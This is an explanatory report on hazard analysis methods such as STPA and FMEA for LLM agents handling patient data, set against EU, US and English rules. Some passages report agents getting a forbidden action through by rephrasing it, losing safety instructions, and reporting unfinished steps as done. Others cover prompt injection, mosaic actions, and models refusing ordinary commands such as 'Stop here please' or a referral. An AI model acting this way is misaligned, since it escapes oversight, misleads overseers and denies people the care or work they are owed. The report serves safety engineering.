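# Hazard analysis of LLM agents in safety-critical and privacy-sensitive work

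## What hazard analysis is and why LLM agents need it

Hazard analysis is how engineers work out, before a system goes into use, which of its states could lead to harm and how to prevent them. Its older techniques date from the 1950s, and it is used mainly in fields such as aviation, chemical processing and nuclear power. Slides from 2018 hosted by INCOSE, the professional society of systems engineers, define it as identifying the operational scenarios that can lead to a hazard. Engineers then change the system's design, or the way people operate it, so that those scenarios cannot happen or do less damage.

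Hazard analysis mostly did not cover large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, because a program that only answers questions cannot open a valve. But an LLM agent can take actions, such as changing a patient's record or sending a letter to another hospital.

### What changes when a model can act

An LLM takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that chooses and calls software tools in a loop to carry out a task. Developers give the model written instructions, which describe its role and limits, and a set of tools, which are functions in other software such as "find patient" or "send letter". An ordinary program runs the loop. It passes the text so far to the model, reads the output, runs any tool call, adds the result to the text and repeats until the task ends. The agent's memory is the information it keeps from one step to the next. Most of it is in the context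 window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once, though some agents also keep notes in a file or database.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe a small chat assistant that recommends hiking trails by calling one trail database. As far as they knew, its only constraints were the developers' instructions and the chat provider's safeguards. They treat the LLM as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or make up facts. Anyone who gives an LLM access to medical records should probably start from the same assumption.

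A nurse may catch a wrong dose that a chatbot shows on a screen, but if an agent writes that dose into a record, everyone who later reads the record starts from the wrong number. Reading a record also creates a risk, because its contents enter the agent's context window and the next tool call can send them elsewhere.

The loop creates its own hazards because the agent's output becomes part of its next input. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. An agent rejects an action that its policy forbids, rephrases essentially the same action a few times, and eventually gets it through. A long task overfills the context window, and the safety instructions are lost. An agent performs two steps of a five-step task and reports all five as done. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and doesn't report how often these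 failures occur, and newer models may do better on some of them. Analysts can still use the examples to ask whether each failure could happen in their system and what would stop it, since neither question requires a failure rate.

In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, such as a letter or a web page, so that the agent treats that text as an instruction. It works because the developers' instructions and the outside material both reach the model as text, and the model does not reliably distinguish between them.

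### The basic terms, and two meanings of "hazard"

A hazard analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes death, injury, property damage, mission failure, and the loss or leak of sensitive information among them. It teaches STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding unsafe control rather than broken parts.

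Medical device makers use the word "harm" instead. ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Its introduction names data as a kind of property, and its scope includes data and systems security. But when a record leaks, the hospital still has its copy and the patient is physically unhurt, so someone has to argue that damage has occurred. "Loss" covers the leak without argument, so it is the better word for an agent that handles health data.

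The term "hazard" causes confusion because it has more than one definition. Leveson and Thomas define it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. ISO defines it as a "potential source of harm" and uses a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard.

Suppose a hospital's software displays a medication record that omits a patient's known penicillin allergy. A prescriber relies on the display and orders penicillin, and the patient takes it and goes into anaphylactic shock.

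| Part of the case | STPA sense | ISO 14971 sense |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, for this patient | Part of the surroundings | Hazard |
| The system displays a record without the known allergy | Hazard | An event leading towards the hazardous situation |
| The patient takes the drug | Worst-case conditions | Hazardous situation |
| Anaphylactic shock | Loss | Harm |

Even the ISO column is open to dispute. The Johner Institute's consultancy article *hazard and hazardous situation* points out that the standard lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard, alongside chemicals and electrical energy, and that this often confuses manufacturers because wrong information doesn't injure anyone directly. One device maker may therefore enter the penicillin as the hazard, and another the faulty display.

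Two teams can therefore fill in a column headed "hazard" with different rows of this table and not notice. The choice also affects what designers try to fix. They can do a good deal about a record that omits an allergy, but they can't remove penicillin from use. Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around what the designers control for this reason. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. From here on, "hazard" means the system state.

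The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms. It defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could damage an organisation or individuals through an information system, by unauthorised access, disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or by denial of service. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A *threat source* can be a situation that triggers a weakness by accident, so a threat in this sense does not always involve an attacker. In everyday speech the word implies an attacker, so a reader should check which sense an analysis uses.

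ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. One of the definitions NIST lists similarly combines the likelihood of a threat with its potential impact. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, instead measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the limits on the system's behaviour. Her definition is easier to apply when the failure rate is unknown, as it usually is for a new agent.

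That leaves safety, security and privacy to define. The INCOSE slides define safety as the absence of losses, including intentional ones. Leveson, in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, likewise treats security as part of safety and counts the loss of protected information as a loss. Most organisations separate the two, using safety for injury, usually accidental, and security for unauthorised access to systems and information or interference with them. Privacy concerns whether personal data goes only where the person and the rules allow. *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mentions personal privacy only as something that confidentiality protects, which is too narrow for an agent. If an agent with valid credentials copies a patient's psychiatric history into a letter to her physiotherapist about her knee, the patient loses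 privacy even though nobody has broken in and the physiotherapist is authorised to receive the letter.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Older hazard analysis techniques treat accidents as chains of failures. One part breaks, which causes another to break, and eventually somebody is hurt. Engineers who see accidents this way make the parts more reliable and put barriers between them.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) set out an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). One of its cases is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound the alarm. The computer had just added catalyst and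 had only begun to raise the cooling flow when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and froze the settings, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The relief valve lifted and the reactor discharged its contents into the air.

The sensor, the computer and the valve all did their jobs, and the gearbox's low oil was harmless in itself. A more reliable computer would still have held the cooling water flow fixed. Leveson argues that safety belongs to the whole system and emerges from the way its parts interact. In her view, it is meaningless to talk about the safety of a single valve without considering the plant around it, although it makes sense to measure the valve's reliability.

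STAMP therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management board, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on its process model, which is its internal picture of the process's state. Accidents happen when the commands do not keep the system within its safety constraints, and a common reason is that the process model does not match the process's actual state. Leveson and Thomas discuss the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, and the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

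The model carries over to LLM agents fairly well. An agent's process model is largely the text in its context window, which can be out of date, incomplete or planted by someone else. Much of the danger lies in the interactions. In a constructed example, an agent opens a patient's record, which it needs for the task and has permission to read. It then looks up a rare drug interaction with a public search tool, which it also has permission to use, and includes the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis in the search string. Both tools worked and both permission checks passed. The disclosure came from using one tool after the other, so inspecting each separately would not reveal it. The system lacked a constraint on the combination, namely that text from a record must not reach a public tool.

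Bellay and colleagues call such sequences mosaic actions and give the example of several innocuous tasks that add up to a cyber-attack. They attribute the problem partly to the models' weak reasoning. Better models may well recognise more of these sequences, but a model can only recognise what its context shows. If nothing in the context marks the search tool as public, or the text as a patient's, even the best model has little evidence of a problem.

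LLMs fit STAMP less neatly in one respect. Leveson holds that software does not fail the way hardware does; it does exactly what its developers intended, and what they intended turns out to be unsafe. This describes the reactor computer, but not a model that ignores a plain instruction on one run and follows it on the next. STAMP can account for such a model because it still includes component failure as one cause among several, but an analyst of an agent has to consider both the model's unpredictable misbehavior and the interactions that go wrong even when the model behaves correctly.

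The term "inadequate control" seems broad enough to fit almost any accident after the fact, which is a reason to treat STAMP as advice on where to look. Leveson and Thomas themselves call it a set of assumptions about how accidents occur.

### Why testing is not enough

Most LLM developers check their systems by testing them, so it is fair to ask what hazard analysis adds.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. It measures how often a model gets those tasks right, which hazard analysis cannot do. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accept that good scores are necessary but argue that they don't establish safety, because they describe only a component. In one of their examples, developers built a model to allocate extra healthcare to high-risk patients and used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States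 spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Such a model can predict costs very accurately. The error was in choosing costs as the thing to predict, so a test that scores predictions against costs would not expose it.

Good results in one setting are also a poor guide to how a system will perform in another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by citing its successful record in a military tanker. The installation in the airliner differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. A hospital that accepts an agent because it worked well in an insurer's back office reasons in much the same way.

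In red teaming, people deliberately attack or provoke a system to make it misbehave. Kroll and colleagues describe it as probing for known failure modes, though good red teams also find unexpected ones. A successful attack is excellent evidence because the system actually misbehaved. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because it covers only what those people tried, in the time they had, on the version they tested. Red teaming also requires a working agent, and by the time one exists, decisions about which tools it gets may be hard to reverse. STPA can begin while the system is still a description on paper.

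Incident review works backward from an accident to its causes. Leveson and Thomas use a separate method for this, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Incident review gives more detail about real causes than any other method, but only after an accident has happened. Before deployment, a team can review only other people's incidents, which is still worth doing. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, after a change in the composition of the catalyst. By Leveson's account, the same change had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions had prevented an explosion.

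Moerdijk also shows how hazard analysis can go wrong. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated them. Leveson counts the hazard analysts' mistaken understanding of the plant among the important causes of the accident. Analysts can only examine the states they can imagine, and a false assumption makes them overlook some. They also cannot tell from the analysis alone how often an agent will take an unsafe action. They need tests for that, and Leveson and Thomas recommend using the scenarios from the analysis to define the test cases.

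It is still uncertain how much hazard analysis reveals about LLM products in practice, because the published examples are few and mostly demonstrations. Hong and colleagues analysed their trail assistant with an LLM's help and listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Some were obvious, such as wrong answers. They say they would not have thought of others without the analysis, such as the assistant sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas or out in hazardous conditions. However, they were judging their own exercise, on an application they chose because it looked harmless, and they did not check how many of the 50 hazards ever occurred.

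## Choosing a method: what laws and standards require

The law usually requires an organisation to assess the risks before it gives an LLM agent access to personal data, but rarely prescribes a method. Analysts can therefore choose between STPA and several older methods, and their choice affects which problems they find.

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A hospital's referral agent reads a GP's letter, opens the patient's record, picks a specialist clinic, drafts a referral, and sends it after a clinician approves it.

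### How each method works

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team examines a system part by part, or a process step by step. For each part or step, the team lists the ways it could fail, called failure modes, with their causes and effects. The team scores each failure mode for severity, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000 on ten-point scales. Teams usually set a cut-off and work on the failure modes that score above it.

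*A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (Yamaguchi and Thomas, 2019) describes an FMEA of TomoTherapy, a radiotherapy machine that turns its beam around the patient in a spiral. One failure mode was misidentifying the next patient when calling them in. The FMEA team gave the cause as "lack of attention" and scored it 84.

Such a number can mislead if one of its scales runs the wrong way, so the scales are worth checking first. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a detectability scale on which the top score means that existing controls will very probably catch the problem. The TomoTherapy scale ran the other way, with the top score for the failures hardest to detect. If the 2017 paper's scale were multiplied in as described, it would push easily caught failures up the list.

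An FMEA of the referral agent should find that the record search can return the wrong patient and that the letter tool can time out. It is less likely to find that the agent can copy part of a record into a public search tool, because every step succeeds when that happens. An experienced analyst might still list this as a failure mode, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines how a system could deviate from its intended design. A mixed team of five or six people, with a leader, usually does this by applying guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *other than*, *early* and *late* to each flow or step. For "the agent sends the referral to the clinic", *no* gives a referral that is never sent, *late* gives an urgent referral sent after a week, and *other than* gives a letter to the wrong clinic. *As well as* gives a correct letter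 with the patient's psychiatric history added. An FMEA could easily miss this last deviation, since the letter arrives as planned. But the team can only apply guide words to the flows in its description of the system, so it won't ask about data passing from the record to the search tool if the description omits that flow.

Fault tree analysis works backward from one unwanted event. The analyst asks what could cause it, then asks the same about each cause, stopping at basic events that need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the unwanted event.

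Suppose a referral reaches the wrong clinic only if the agent picks the wrong clinic (A) and the clinician approves the letter anyway (B). The probability of this is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If A and B were independent, with invented probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 1,000. But a clinician who checks the letter against the agent's summary will tend to miss errors that appear in both. P(B given A) could then be close to 1, and the result close to 1 in 100. Using one LLM to check another creates the same problem if both misread the same letter. A fault tree can therefore show how many safeguards stand between an error and a loss, but its probabilities for an agent are not very reliable.

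Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination for severity (S), exposure (E, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C, whether the people involved could still avoid harm). S and C go up to 3 and E up to 4. A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). If no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B and 7 gives ASIL A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

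Controllability is the part of HARA most worth borrowing, because assessing it makes the team ask who could still step in. A clinician can correct a draft, but a patient whose diagnosis has gone to the wrong people can do nothing about it and may never find out. The rest of HARA transfers less well because the analysis starts from a malfunction and so, like FMEA, has trouble with harm that arises when everything works. A separate automotive standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

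*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine LLMs could do the rating on industrial HARA cases, all about unintended drive force. The models were very good at naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for the causal chain behind the hazardous event. The best macro-F1 (an accuracy score that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones) for the final safety level was 0.261 out of 1. When prompted to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly rated 41.0% of level A, B and C cases as QM, compared with 14.9% without that prompt.

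STPA has four steps. The team first defines the losses and hazards, and restates each hazard as a constraint the system must enforce. It then draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Next, it takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each such case is called an unsafe control action. Finally, the team works out why each one might happen, and why the system might fail to carry out a safe command.

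Yamaguchi and Thomas applied these steps to TomoTherapy. One unsafe control action was the operator starting treatment when the wrong patient is present, which is close to the FMEA's failure mode. But they found five scenarios that could lead to it. In one, a patient with a similar-sounding name answers "yes" over the intercom. In another, the operator assumes that reception has already checked the patient's identity. These scenarios allowed them to propose specific fixes, such as a system that stays locked until the patient's wristband matches the treatment file, whereas "lack of attention" as a cause suggests little more than a reminder to pay attention.

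In the referral agent, each call to the search tool is a command, so the team has to ask in what contexts the call would be unsafe. Once someone asks, it is fairly obvious that the call would be unsafe if the search text contained data from a record.

| Method | Where it starts | What it finds well in an agent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part or step | Tools that fail or return wrong data | Harm from steps that all succeed |
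| HAZOP | Each intended flow | Late, missing, excessive or misdirected output | Flows that nobody described |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | How many safeguards must fail together | Events that nobody chose to analyse |
| HARA | A malfunction in a situation | Whether anyone could still prevent the harm | Harm without a malfunction |
| STPA | Losses, then commands | Permitted actions that are unsafe in context | Controllers missing from the diagram, and how often anything happens |

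### Does STPA find what FMEA misses?

Supporters of STPA often claim that it finds problems that FMEA overlooks. Radiotherapy is a good field for testing this because hospitals have used both methods in it. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 published analyses, of which about three quarters used FMEA and six used STPA.

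Pawlicki, Samost and Leveson (2016), in *Application of Systems and Control Theory-Based Hazard Analysis to Radiation Oncology*, reported on both FMEA and STPA for radiosurgery, which delivers precisely aimed, high doses of radiation. According to Hindmarsh and colleagues, the FMEA found 132 failure modes, and the STPA found 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. The difference in counts proves little, because one failure mode can have many causes. According to Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, the conclusion of the comparison was that the two methods should not be expected to give the same results, and that STPA is helpful for a new system whose failure modes aren't yet known. Most LLM agents are new systems of this kind.

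Yamaguchi and Thomas found 99 unsafe control actions in TomoTherapy and made the stronger claim that STPA covers a broader range of causes than FMEA. But Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and they thank Leveson for helping to direct the research. They also compared their own new analysis with an FMEA that other people had done for another purpose and that focused on human error. They report the FMEA's results inconsistently, as 104 failure modes in one place and as 74 failure modes with 30 causes in another. Hindmarsh and colleagues list the two underlying FMEA papers with 74 and 30 hazards, which add up to 104, so Yamaguchi and Thomas probably mistook 30 failure modes for causes.

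Sulaman and colleagues, who had no part in inventing STPA, got a more even result. They studied a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. Of the 21 hazards they found with FMEA, 8 did not match any from their earlier STPA. Of the 22 from STPA, 11 have no FMEA counterpart in their table, although their diagram shows 9. They conclude that the methods deliver similar results. However, STPA produced more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, and FMEA found no component interaction hazards that STPA had missed. Neither method found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver does little in this system.

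These comparisons count what each method produced, but none checks which of the predicted problems later occurred. Foote and colleagues mention one team that did check its FMEA, after using an adaptive radiotherapy system for a year. The team found that some of its original concerns had not applied and that several failures it had not anticipated had occurred. Foote and colleagues did not check their own STPA this way, because they changed the workflow while analysing it and could not measure the effect on errors.

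STPA can also miss problems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers control actions during the development of a machine-learning component. Plain STPA found only some of what DeepSTPA found. The paper introduced DeepSTPA, so the comparison isn't independent, but the result is plausible because analysts using STPA examine only the commands on their diagram. If a hospital leaves the model's supplier off the diagram, the analysis won't cover what happens when the supplier changes the model.

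So the claim holds in a weaker form. STPA helps more with interactions and with the reasons behind an unsafe action, but FMEA finds some hazards that STPA misses. None of these comparisons involved an LLM agent.

STPA also takes a lot of work. Foote and colleagues identified 496 unsafe control actions for 119 control actions. Their team of seven met for an hour each month for a year and worked several hours between meetings. The team classified more of the results under workflow delays and stress than under patient injury.

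### What the law requires, and of whom

| Duty | Who must do it | What results | Prescribed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | A data protection impact assessment | None, but four required contents |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A documented risk management system | None, but a continuous process with testing |
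| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers, including public bodies | A fundamental rights impact assessment, with notice to the authority | None, but six required contents |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Healthcare providers, insurers and others it covers, and contractors that handle their health data | A written risk analysis | None |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer of a medical device | A risk management file | None |
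| DCB0129 (England) | The manufacturer of a health IT system | A risk management plan, hazard log and clinical safety case report | None |
| DCB0160 (England) | The health organisation that deploys it | The same three documents for its own setting | None |

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the hospital is normally the controller of its patients' data even if it buys the agent from a supplier. It must do the assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, which under the law includes large-scale use of health data. The hospital has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed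 a common template and methodology for these assessments. Until the proposal becomes law, controllers can choose their own method.

The AI Act applies these duties only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare. Drafting and routing letters is probably not on that list. But an agent that ranks referrals by urgency may count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would also make it high-risk. A hospital that builds such an agent for its own use is both the provider and the deployer, so it must meet the requirements of Article 9.

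Legislators have postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European standards bodies have been drafting one on risk management, prEN 18228. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these rules, so device makers should check the status of that proposal.

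Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, and only for uses in Annex III. A public hospital whose agent is high-risk only because it is a medical device does not have to do one. A hospital that does have to can build on its data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

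In the United States, HIPAA requires an accurate and thorough assessment of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. The assessment must cover all such information the organisation holds, so analysing the agent alone is not enough. A company that runs the agent on a hospital's records must also do its own assessment. In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter rules that would require, among other things, a technology inventory and a yearly review. The current rules apply until a final rule replaces them.

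ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, is a voluntary standard that device makers follow to satisfy regulators. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring manufacturers to identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and control the risks, judge the remaining risk, and keep using information from during and after production. AAMI 34971 (2023) is guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. It keeps the same process but adds prompts about issues such as biased training data, people trusting the output too much, and systems that continue to learn. ISO has been preparing an international version, ISO/TS 24971-2.

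The two English standards are information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each requires a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work. The manufacturer passes its safety case to the hospital, which must then examine its own set-up. This division suits an agent because the manufacturer cannot know which tools and records the hospital will connect. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, whose current versions date from 2018.

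### Is a privacy loss "harm" under ISO 14971?

Suppose the referral agent tells a physiotherapist about a patient's psychiatric history, which he does not need to know. If he tells no one else and the patient never finds out, the only harm is to her privacy.

Under ISO 14971, data counts as property, so an agent that deletes or corrupts a record does harm, but here the record is intact. The standard also covers data and systems security. However, it measures every risk by the probability and severity of *harm*, so a security problem counts only if it leads to harm.

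But if she finds out and becomes ill with distress, or stops telling her doctors things they need to know, that is damage to health, and the manufacturer should include it. This is easier to argue under DCB0129 and DCB0160, because their definition of harm includes psychological trauma.

The ordinary definition of harm seems too narrow. The 2010 edition of IEC 80001-1, a related standard on hospital networks that include medical devices, added breaches of data and system security to its definition. Its drafters probably thought that damage to property did not already cover such breaches.

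A pure privacy loss therefore probably does not count as harm under ISO 14971. A manufacturer can still record it, but a risk management file can satisfy the standard without it. Recital 75 of the GDPR, by contrast, includes non-material damage and lists the loss of confidentiality of data protected by professional secrecy.

### What the standards for AI components add

FMEA and HARA assume that engineers can define correct behaviour and then look for departures from it. Correct behaviour is often unclear for an LLM, and some newer documents try to address this. None of them is binding on hospitals, but they contain useful questions.

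ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it, and uses of AI by how much they affect safety. An LLM probably belongs in or near the class that those standards cover least, so a designer would do better to use ordinary software for the safety function. The report contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series.

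ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that HARA leaves out, which occurs when a vehicle function works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people foreseeably misuse it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the automotive standards to AI components. It also covers value alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour fits human values and what people intend the system to do. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO uses when a full standard would take too long.

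In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover applied these automotive standards to LLMs that control vehicles. Their safety argument addresses one hazardous event, delayed steering, and considers two possible causes. The model might respond too slowly, which they treated under ISO 21448, or it might not do what the driver wants, which they treated under ISO/PAS 8800.

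They then ran Talk2Drive, an existing open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and an LLM turns the text into a vehicle command. They spoke 30 commands to it with each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds from speech to vehicle command. Gemini took up to 105 seconds.

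When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. In another run, the transcription program turned "Slow down and move to the right lane" into an empty string, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. In a parking test, the program transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" into Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still issued a command, the same one the other three models chose.

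The experiment shows that these failures can happen, and the paper claims no more than that. The paper also reports that the models agreed with a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but this agreement is a poor measure of safety because the rule itself turned "Please speed up" into a change to the left lane, and all four models agreed with it. Newer models, which may refuse less or answer faster, have since replaced all four.

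The appraisal's findings about the standards will probably remain relevant for longer. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800. Some of its suggestions, such as changing how the model learns from rewards, are usually practical only for the company that trains the model. A deployer can state the intended values in the instructions, but this works only if the model obeys them. Both branches of the safety argument remained incomplete, partly because it was unclear how a monitor would catch misaligned commands.

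Like the carmaker, a hospital buys a general-purpose model whose training it did not control. Speed matters less for a referral letter than for steering, but refusals and actions based on garbled input matter just as much. An agent that refuses to process a suicide-risk referral, or drafts one from a scan it could not read, can delay or misdirect care even when no component has failed.

### Choosing a method and using it for several duties

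The choice of method should depend on what the agent can do. If it can change records, send data outside or call several tools in a row, the team should use STPA as the main method, because most of the danger comes from actions that are safe in one context and unsafe in another. If the agent only drafts text and a person carries out every action, a HAZOP session over its inputs and outputs may be enough, but the team should still check whether the agent sends text to any outside service while drafting.

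Other methods can fill particular gaps. FMEA suits the ordinary software that the safety constraints depend on, such as the tool gateway that checks each call, because how that software fails matters a great deal. A fault tree is useful when a loss is so serious that someone needs to count the safeguards against it. HARA is necessary only where ISO 26262 applies, though any team can assess controllability as HARA does.

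People who know the method rarely know the work as well. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists with experience of hazard analysis led the STPA, together with physicists and radiation therapists who worked with the machine. A hospital could pair an outside analyst with the clerks and clinicians who handle referrals.

One analysis can then supply most of the documents, provided its list of losses includes both injury and disclosure from the start. The team keeps a single table of hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints, and marks which duties each row helps to meet. For the illustrative agent, an urgent referral sent a week late goes into the DCB0160 hazard log, and also into the ISO 14971 file if the agent is a medical device. The letter with the unneeded psychiatric history goes into the data protection assessment, or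 the HIPAA analysis in the United States, and also into the hazard log if the disclosure could traumatise the patient.

Each document also requires something that STPA does not produce. ISO 14971 requires an estimate of probability and severity and a judgement on the risk that remains, and the English standards require the Clinical Safety Officer's approval. HIPAA requires the analysis to cover health data that the agent never handles. The GDPR requires the hospital to show that the processing is necessary, and it makes sense to do this before analysing the hazards. If the agent can write a knee referral without reading psychiatric notes, the hospital can remove the agent's access to them, so that it can no longer copy them into the letter.

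## Defining the losses, the hazards and who controls what

STPA starts by listing the losses the analysis should prevent and then diagramming who controls what. Omissions at this stage carry through the rest of the analysis, because analysts trace every later finding back to a listed loss and look for unsafe commands only among those in the diagram.

From here on, the example is a fuller version of the invented referral agent. A hospital clinician decides a patient needs an outside specialist and starts the agent. The agent reads the patient's record, which includes scanned letters from GPs, and writes a referral. Once the clinician approves the referral, the agent sends it to the specialist, books the appointment and adds a note to the record. It has four tools, `read_record`, `send_referral`, `book_appointment` and `write_note`, and no public search tool. A tool gateway checks each call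 and can refuse it. The language model runs on its supplier's servers.

### From what people value to what they could lose

Leveson and Thomas derive losses by listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values and translating each value into a loss. Hong and colleagues also include people whom the system affects only indirectly, which they say goes further than is usual in STPA. For their trail assistant, these included local businesses, whose value "community engagement" became the loss "lack of community engagement". A loss worded this way doesn't describe anything happening to anyone. It is probably better to ask each stakeholder for a specific outcome they would not accept.

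| Stakeholder | What they value | An outcome they would not accept |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Timely treatment, and a say in who knows about it | A cancer grows because the referral never arrived |
| The patient's mother | Her own privacy | A knee surgeon's office learns of her Huntington's disease from the family history |
| Another patient with the same name | An accurate record | Someone else's allergy appears in it |
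| The outside specialist | A letter that is safe to act on | He treats the patient on the basis of an invented test result |
| The approving clinician | Answering only for her own decisions | She takes the blame for a letter that changed after she approved it |
| Hospital management | Being able to answer a complaint | Nobody can reconstruct why a letter went where it did |

Only the clinician uses the agent, and the mother and the other patient may not know it exists. A team that asked only users what they wanted would hear a lot about speed and convenience and could miss half of this table.

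The outcomes reduce to four losses:

- L-1: Harm to a person's health
- L-2: Disclosure of personal data to someone not entitled to it
- L-3: Corruption of a patient's record, so that staff can't rely on it
- L-4: Inability to show who decided what

L-4 is the least familiar loss, but when it occurs, a patient cannot contest a decision and the hospital cannot learn from one. The examples in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agents fail (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), include harm for which no one is identifiably liable and audit trails too poor for an investigation. Another example, an agent that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session, belongs under L-2. The examples are illustrative and the severity ratings are the survey team's own judgement, so the survey can help check a list for gaps but not rank it.

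Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component or a cause, such as "human error", when defining a loss. They also tell analysts to write down any losses they exclude. The referral analysis excludes cost, the hospital's reputation and the effect on clerks' jobs. Another hospital might include them, and writing the exclusions down lets the clerks object to them.

The list can also grow too long, as it did for the trail assistant. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but they warn that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. This is plausible, since people still have to read and judge whatever the model produces.

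### Finding the privacy losses

L-2 is harder to fill in than L-1, because people asked about privacy tend to think of hackers. The privacy impact assessment that the law already requires of a hospital may not identify all the losses. Issues in Science and Technology's *Time to Modernize Privacy Risk Assessment* criticises such assessments for describing systems more than analysing them, and for seldom considering knock-on effects. An assessment might cover the letter to the specialist, for example, and overlook the copy that the specialist's office sends to an insurer.

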